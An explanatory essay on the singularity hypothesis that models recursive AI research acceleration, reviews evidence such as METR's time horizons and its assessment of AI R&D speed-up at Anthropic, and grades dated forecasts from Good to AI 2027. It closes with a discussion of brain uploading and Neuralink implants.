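Chalmers's argument counts generations, but the believers' claim is about time. A simple growth model connects the two. Let S be the AI's ability, measured by how fast it does research, and let R be the total amount of research to date. The model has two rules:

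S = R^r

growth of R per month = S (in suitable units)

The number r is the return on research. Doubling the total research doubles the AI's ability if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

To double S, the AI has to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI now works twice as fast. Dividing by two gives the result: each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. When r is above 1 the doublings get shorter, and when r is below 1 they get longer. Here are the times if the first doubling takes 12 months:

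| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.5 months | 12 months | 16.2 months |
| Third | 7.6 months | 12 months | 21.7 months |
| Fourth | 6.0 months | 12 months | 29.3 months |
| Fifth | 4.8 months | 12 months | 39.4 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 52 months | 10 years | 53 years |

Both cases start with the same AI and a first doubling that takes 12 months. With r at 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last. The series 12 + 9.5 + 7.6 + … adds up to about 58 months, so in the model, infinitely many doublings happen in less than five years. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows but never stops.

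No real system reaches infinity. In the r = 1.5 case, ability has grown about a thousandfold by month 52, and the model puts all the remaining doublings in the last six months. Long before the end of that period, the AI would run into limits that are not in the model. Energy is finite, new chip factories take time to build, and r itself would fall as the best ideas ran out. Thorstad gives the example of a well-known 1960 model of world population, which was fitted to a period of accelerating growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth slowed instead. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits, but sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near them. The practical question is how many doublings happen before limits slow the growth.

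Some well-known versions of the argument assume that doublings never get harder. In 1996 Yudkowsky reasoned that computing speed doubles every two years of work, so once AIs do the work, the next doublings would take two years, one year, six months, three months, and so on, reaching infinity after four years. In the model, this is the extreme case in which r is infinite and each doubling takes half as long as the last. According to Thorstad, Nick Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* reaches infinity in 18 months. Bostrom assumed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the effort had risen steeply.

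### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad says that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, just as the fish left in a pond are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but between 1971 and 2014 the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from the people working on them.

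He is surely right that ideas get harder to find, but the model already accounts for that, and r can still be above 1. In his own chip figures, research productivity collapsed from 1971 to 2014, yet transistor counts doubled about 21 times while yearly research effort doubled only about four times. If total research grew at roughly the same rate as yearly effort, r for transistor counts is about 5. If research caused only half of the improvement, r is still between 2 and 3.

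Transistor counts don't measure research ability, though, and Thorstad has a better argument here. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and several other tasks. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call them 33 million times as intelligent. If research speed rises only with the fifth root of the transistor count, a 33-million-fold increase makes research about 32 times faster, r falls to about 1, and the explosion disappears. The same history can therefore support either an explosion or steady growth, depending on how much better hardware speeds up research.

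Many believers expect the loop to run mainly through software, because an AI can rewrite an algorithm faster than anyone can build a factory. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) used a central estimate of about 1.2 for r in AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both cases in the table, so we can't tell from it whether progress would run away.

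Thorstad puts the burden of proof on believers because sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary. That is a fair standard for the full singularity hypothesis, which he defines as growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But he concedes that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". This matters because an AI that starts near the human level doesn't need an explosion to pass it. Even with r at 0.7, the model gives a 32-fold gain in about ten years.

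### Experiments and tasks that resist automation

The model treats thinking as the only limit on research, but AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas by training and running AI models. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With the same computing power, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour.

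In the worked example, if computing power is fixed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r exceeds about 1.8. In the r = 1.5 case, which earlier reached infinity in under five years, each doubling now takes about 8% longer than the last. The exponents are assumptions, and different ones would move the threshold. But anyone who cites an r slightly above 1 as evidence of a coming explosion needs to say what happens to the supply of computers.

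Better models bring in revenue that companies can use to buy computing power for the next models. This loop could also speed up progress, but it depends on customers, power stations and chip factories, so it is slower and easier to interrupt than a loop inside software. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. Todd notes that total revenue growth can accelerate even if no single company's growth does, because Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and making up more of the total.

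Some tasks may also resist automation. Thorstad points out that if AI could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the last tenth, the whole process would become at most ten times faster. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, applies similar reasoning to programming. If a team spends half its time on work other than coding, and the coding can't proceed without that work, even instant coding would at most double the team's output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions.

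Even with this limit, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. AI developers are also working on the tenth of the work that AI can't yet speed up, and the limit would last only until they succeeded. Kurzweil has a related answer to physical limits. According to Fisher and Severini, he accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one takes over and improves faster. That has often happened in computing, but it doesn't guarantee that a replacement will be ready when the current technology reaches its limit.

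### How long a task can AI do?

The best-known measure of how fast AI has been improving is METR's "time horizon". Researchers give a model many tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled humans need for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. One eight-hour task, for example, is to rewrite a trading program so that it runs much faster on specialised chips. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2, released in 2019, could handle tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 reached about three hours in 2025.

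METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since risen to a doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Thorstad complained in 2024 that nobody had produced a plausible measure of intelligence that was growing exponentially, but the time horizon is at least a candidate.

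The exact figures are less solid than the trend. A model that succeeds half the time is not yet reliable, and METR's 2025 paper found that horizons were about five times shorter at an 80% success rate and that models did much worse on messier, less structured tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that the upper bound for the horizon of one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times the central estimate. It also reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

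Even a precise trend would not settle the argument about runaway progress. A constant doubling time, however short, is ordinary exponential growth, like the middle column of the table. An explosion needs doubling times that keep shrinking because AI is doing the research. They have shrunk from about seven months to 3.6, but there is another explanation. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, puts the pace before 2024 at about threefold growth a year and links the faster pace since then to reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries a task repeatedly and gets rewards for success. AI companies initially spent little on this and could raise their spending very quickly for a while. The post predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of their computing power. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

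More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. One method in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, fills in the gaps between record-setting models to avoid this mistake.

### How much AI research does AI do?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. This has greatly changed how their staff work, but it doesn't show how much faster the research goes, for the reason Kwa gives. Staff estimates of the speed-up are not much better evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's survey of its own employees and judged it weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, Anthropic's framing of them was a problem, and earlier METR research had shown that people estimate their own speed-up badly.

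The best public evidence comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing budgets, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. This surprised some well-informed people, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

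Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks behind the estimate have clear right answers. According to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers, so readers can't check it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That bears directly on Thorstad's objection, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

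Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more computers for experiments, and Tadepalli argues that counting this extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but training compute is separate from the compute researchers use to test ideas. The dispute is partly about how to divide credit when each input makes the other more useful, but it still matters for a runaway because AI can't produce more computers simply by becoming better at research.

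The pace of AI progress also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the highest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the plausible cause is AI rather than extra computing power. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks it already has. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

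Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A single doubling of the pace shows that AI is already useful in AI research, which many sceptics doubted not long ago, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. The next doubling could take more time or less, so the first is weak evidence about r. A second doubling that took less time than the first would be better evidence, provided the supply of computers for research grew no faster than before.

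How quickly AI passes human ability also depends on which parts of research it can do. Companies can train models by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, but a good choice of research direction is harder to reward when nobody will know for months whether it was good. METR's November tests included some tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Chalmers allowed for this gap, in which programming ability improves faster than the abilities that would make it matter most.

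## How have the dated predictions held up?

People have been offering dates for the singularity for more than a century, even though a growth model cannot predict a date when its most important number is uncertain. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025, but this did not happen.

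Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching a human brain takes about ten trillion calculations a second. He extrapolated the falling price of computing and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Around 2001 Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which still planned to write an AI itself, guessed that its program would pass human ability between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

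Kurzweil has repeatedly claimed that an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). He expects that merging with AI will multiply people's intelligence a billionfold by 2045, and calls that the singularity. The most detailed recent forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent.

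| Forecast | What it predicted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by the end of 2000 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Brain-level computing power in a supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 computer by 2030 | The hardware came early, but a humanlike mind did not come with it |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
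| Singularity Institute, about 2001 | Its own AI passes human ability by 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 | Three years left |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity by 2045 | Nineteen years left |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Automated programming, then superintelligence, during 2027 | Running behind schedule, but 2027 has not begun |

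Good gave his forecast only a better-than-even chance, so one miss is weak evidence about his judgement. Supercomputers reached the speed Moravec had specified around 2000, and graphics cards costing less than $1,000 reached it in the late 2010s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, call this kind of progress "grind", meaning steady work by many engineers, and think people forecast it fairly well. AI might also need "insight", meaning ideas that nobody has had yet, and people forecast those badly. Many of the predictions they studied relied on the assumption that enough computing power would produce AI.

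Their example of an insight whose timing is hard to predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In 2024 one enthusiast gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, during 2025. Taylor marked the forecast false in *2025 in AI predictions*. On 20 November 2026, less than eleven months after the end of 2025, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The community around the proof-checking language Lean certified it the next day.

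### What counts as a hit?

The thirty years that Vinge allowed for acquiring the means to create superhuman intelligence ran out in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Believers and critics may agree about what every system can do and disagree about whether he was right only because they interpret "means" differently. Believers can point out that the much stronger systems of 2026 came from developing the same methods, while critics can reply that nothing in 2023 was superhuman in general and nobody then knew how to make it so. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) set a clearer test that no AI passes yet, which is to surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

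Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has a similar problem because he has given more than one version of it. Armstrong and Sotala quote him predicting that a computer will pass the Turing test by then, which means that a judge cannot tell it from a person in a typed conversation. That is far easier than doing everything any human can do, and its difficulty depends on how much time the judge has and how much they know about AI. Kurzweil accepted a definite version in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 under written rules about the judges and the length of the interviews. His 2045 forecast has no such rules. He has said in some statements that intelligence will multiply a billionfold and in others a millionfold, and nobody has a unit for measuring either increase.

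Loose wording also makes the predictions hard to judge. In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86% accurate, while some independent estimates were much lower, as *Machines of Loving Grace* notes. Sam Altman could announce in 2026 that the singularity had arrived, partly because nobody had agreed on what would count as one.

Taylor had the same difficulty grading predictions about 2025. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Taylor called this mostly false, but noted that it is hard to grade because AI is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked that false "in the relevant sense", arguing that counting lines is the wrong measure. AI does now write most of the leading laboratories' code, so Amodei was wrong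 more about the timing than the direction. Most of the predictions Taylor checked had overestimated AI, though people who expect little to happen in a year seldom make memorable predictions.

In 2025, Anthropic made the more checkable forecast that by late 2026 or early 2027, AI would match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines and be able to work alone for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this would be clearly proven wrong by the middle of 2027. It predicted that by early 2027, AI would usually succeed at tasks that take a skilled research engineer a full working day. METR's time horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models suggests that this more modest forecast was about right or slightly cautious.

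### Forecasts with a score

In late 2024 the website AI Digest asked people to make numerical predictions about what AI would do by the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared 421 forecasters' answers with what happened. Two of the starting scores below are ranges because OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, while the survey was open.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert level) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
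| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55–72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2–24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

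These forecasters did well, but they were far too cautious about revenue. That is surprising, because most were early in AI careers and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than humans at every task by 2030. The starting revenue figure was a few months old, but that doesn't explain the miss. Even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, threefold growth, the upper end of what many of them assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion. They also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and chemical risk from medium to high, and it did.

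The survey is much less informative about the singularity, because people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. Lifland (2026), in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, suggests that, naively, the group's good benchmark forecasts put the world on track for its median date of 2030. But the same reasoning would support the later forecasters' dates equally well. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still doubt that benchmarks measure what is hard about real work. RE-Bench problems, for example, give quick, clean feedback, while researchers at a real AI company have to work across millions of lines of code.

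Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027* and decided how the survey's questions resolved. Three of his colleagues came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Most questions had clear numerical answers, so he had little room to favour anyone, but an outsider would have been a better judge.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, already had a good record. In 2021 he published a forecast of the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the forecast later read like a garbled but "basically reasonable" history, though the blog's writer, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027* and so is a friendly judge. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the forecast. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

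When the authors published later dates over the following winter, several newspapers reported that they had pushed back their predicted date for the end of humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied that they had never been confident in 2027. They said it was only their most likely year, and the newspapers had compared it with a median, the date by which they gave the event a 50% chance. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less considers it the most likely year, but also thinks there is an 85% chance that the event won't happen then.

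That is a fair correction, but *AI 2027* has the year in its title. Lifland also says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028.

The table gives both men's median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), after coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

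| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

New evidence is a good reason to change a forecast, but it wasn't the only reason these dates sometimes moved by years within months. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly from spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. For anyone planning around a particular year, the size of these shifts is a rough guide to the uncertainty.

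The AI 2027 scenario is unusually easy to grade because it contains many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, and OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than predicted. The scenario also had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo now put the lead at no more than two months.

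In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised their estimate of AI progress to roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, AI would reach the milestone they call the Automated Coder in mid-2027, a few months late. At that point, a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. In the scenario, China also "wakes up" in mid-2026, merges its AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The three authors admitted that this was a clear miss, as they had seen no sign of it.

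The evidence since August is mixed. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up AI software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic is close to that, though it measures something slightly different. But the scenario's pace also implied that models would by now complete three-week programming tasks (120 working hours) 80% of the time. METR's figure is only 27 hours, and that is for success half the time.

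Kokotajlo's latest date rests partly on a calculation about programmer productivity. He estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as productive, an uplift of 2, and that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months. He takes an uplift of about 20 to mark the Automated Coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If today's uplift is 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the growth takes 44 months and the date moves to spring 2030. Two other methods, based on revenue and on METR's time horizons, gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gives it, because the same people guessed the inputs for all three methods, and they concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views without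 noticing.

The August update also made the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The forecasters had not been clear about this before, and some had been assuming the opposite. The new version is more useful for a government deciding whether to intervene, but harder to score. If 2028 passes without an Automated Coder after a year of new regulation, believers and critics could disagree about whether the regulation caused the delay or the forecast was wrong.

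### Salvation just in time

Critics have long suspected that believers choose dates early enough for the singularity to save their own lives. In a 1993 talk, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab looked at everyone she could find who had publicly predicted mind uploading and compared each person's date with the year they would turn seventy. The years matched in every case, but she did not keep the data. In 2007, Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* collected predictions of the singularity and found that about half fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100. Kelly proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, which holds that favourable predictions about technology mostly fall within the predictor's expected lifetime.

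Kelly's own numbers hardly support the claim. Half the predictions fell outside the predictor's lifetime, even on the generous assumption that the predictor lives to 100, which gives a forty-year-old sixty years to be right.

Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sotala, of the Singularity Institute, ran a better test. The Singularity Institute's researchers had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to one year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. For 55 of these predictions, he and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die. If people expect rescue at the last moment, the predicted year should be close to the year of death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's estimated death,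 before or after. In a separate count from the database, which used only each person's earliest prediction and assumed that people die at 80, 19 people expected AI within their lifetimes and 27 expected it afterwards.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested the idea another way, by checking whether older people predict a shorter wait. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would predict a 50-year wait and a 60-year-old a 20-year wait, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be close to −1. In a later version of the same dataset, the correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

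Both tests concern human-level AI, but Maes had asked about uploading. AI Impacts points out that human-level AI doesn't directly save anyone from death, while uploading or a singularity might, so the law could still hold for those. Nobody seems to have tested that on data that survive. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, so he will probably need some of the medical progress he also predicts to live that long. But a wish to be saved doesn't explain well why people who expect AI to kill them predict the dates they do. Half of AI Digest's forecasters expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad.

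Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were made, and predictions that had already failed looked much the same. They also concluded that experts did no better than amateurs, which people still repeat, but that finding came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each had predictions in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again. This time, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists. People who think AGI is close are presumably more likely to choose to work on it.

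A forecaster can honestly keep predicting that AI is about twenty years away, even if it sounds like an excuse. If AI has a steady 3% chance of arriving in any given year, the median is always about 23 years off. Keeping that estimate does mean the forecaster has learned nothing from the wait. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians did not stay a constant distance away. Lifland's went from 39 years away in 2021 to about seven years away in April 2026.

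### The sceptics' dates

Sceptics' predictions have also been wrong, sometimes by more. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players nineteen years later. Lifland based his date of 2060 partly on a sceptical rule of thumb that people who go into AI are biased towards short timelines. He moved the date ten years closer in 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Epoch AI mentions a study in which superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help novices with biological work.

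Sceptics have done better over short periods. In 2025 the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, predicted that no single system would manage more than four tasks from a list of hard ones by the end of that year, and Taylor marked him correct. Musk, by contrast, said in 2025 that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", would come "for sure" by the end of 2026, which is now less than four weeks away.

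Some sceptics have also made predictions for dates still to come. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also predicts that AGI will not be imminent then. One of its reasons, that progress looks slow and incremental, has held up poorly. Another, that AI fails at things people find easy, is still partly true. Kurzweil's deadline is one day earlier, so the two predictions conflict.

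## What do believers mean by merging with AI, and could it work?

Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 depends on people merging with AI, but believers use "merging" to mean three different things. Some mean relying on AI more and more, as people already rely on their phones. Others mean devices that connect a brain to a computer, which a small number of patients now have. The most radical believers mean mind uploading, which nobody has done.

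Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge* treated all of this as one gradual process. He thought the merge had "already started", because phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. It might continue with electrodes in the brain, or with everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". According to Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman had told The New Yorker a year before the essay that "the full-on-crazy version" was to upload our brains into the cloud, and that he would love it.

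If heavy phone use counts as merging, the claim that people will merge with AI can hardly be false. Altman's own example also suggests that dependence is a poor kind of merger. He admitted that he had become extremely addicted to the internet, where algorithms optimise for whatever their makers choose, which may not be what their users want.

### Escaping death and keeping up

People who hope to merge with AI usually want to escape death, keep up with machines, or both. Brains wear out, and nobody can make a spare. If a mind ran as software, people could copy it to a new computer before the old one failed, so it might never have to die. This resembles the religious hope for immortality, but believers expect engineers to achieve it. Altman signed up with Nectome, a start-up that planned to preserve its customers' brains chemically so that someone could upload them later.

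Elon Musk founded Neuralink, the best-known maker of brain implants, in 2016 because he wanted people to keep up with AI. He said its long-term purpose was "to create a high-bandwidth interface to the brain" so that people could be "symbiotic with AI", and complained that communicating through fingers is "just too slow". Altman argued in 2017 that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so it would be safer to have "one team". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* says it is hard to imagine people keeping their grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

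A method that serves one of these aims may do nothing for the other. An implant that lets you type faster won't prevent your death, and an upload that thinks at human speed could still fall behind AI even if it lived for centuries.

### Moravec's surgeon

The best-known description of uploading is a thought experiment in Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. Moravec wanted to show that a person could move into a computer without ever losing consciousness. He also approved of machines as humanity's heirs.

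A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake, and scans the top few millimetres of the brain. It writes a program that imitates this layer, runs it on a computer, and adjusts it until its signals match those of the living tissue. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the layer's outgoing signals with the program's. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer, which no longer has any effect, and starts on the one beneath. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind is running on the computer. The surgeon withdraws its hand, the old body dies, and the computer takes control of a new one.

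The procedure assumes that a program can imitate brain tissue closely enough and that a scanner can collect everything the program needs. Storing the result would be easy, because it would fit on a few hard drives. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) allow 5 bits for the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, which comes to about 50 terabytes.

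Reading those connections is much harder. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, made by slicing a dead fly's brain and imaging the slices. A fly has fewer than 200,000 neurons, while a person has around 100 billion. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what neurons do, such as how their connections change as a person learns. An implant that sent out the brain's contents couldn't replace the scan, because sending 50 terabytes at 10 bits a second would take more than a million years.

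### Kurzweil's extra layers

Kurzweil expects people to extend their brains before they replace them. He describes the neocortex, the brain's wrinkled outer layer, as a hierarchy of modules that recognise patterns, from the edges of a letter at the bottom to irony near the top. Our ancestors gained more neocortex as their skulls grew, and he credits the extra neocortex with making language, art and science possible.

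Kurzweil wants to repeat that step without being limited by the size of the skull. Microscopic robots would enter the brain through its capillaries and wirelessly link the top of the hierarchy to simulated neocortex in distant data centres. People would think with the new layers as naturally as with the old ones. Because computers keep improving and the brain doesn't, the artificial part would eventually do most of the thinking.

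Nobody has built such robots. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. Magnetic coils in a cap would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company has raised $27 million, is experimenting on mice, and displayed a mock-up of the cap.

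### What the devices can do in 2026

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024. A magazine story by the journalist Ashlee Vance, also titled *The Merge*, describes how a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. When Arbaugh thinks about moving a cursor, the electrodes pick up the activity, and software translates it into a command for his computer. The device reads intended movements but doesn't put knowledge into his head.

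Neuralink had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026, according to Reuters. By late November it had more than 30, and permission from the US Food and Drug Administration for a "pivotal" trial, the type of study that could support an application to sell the device. The implant is still experimental, Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

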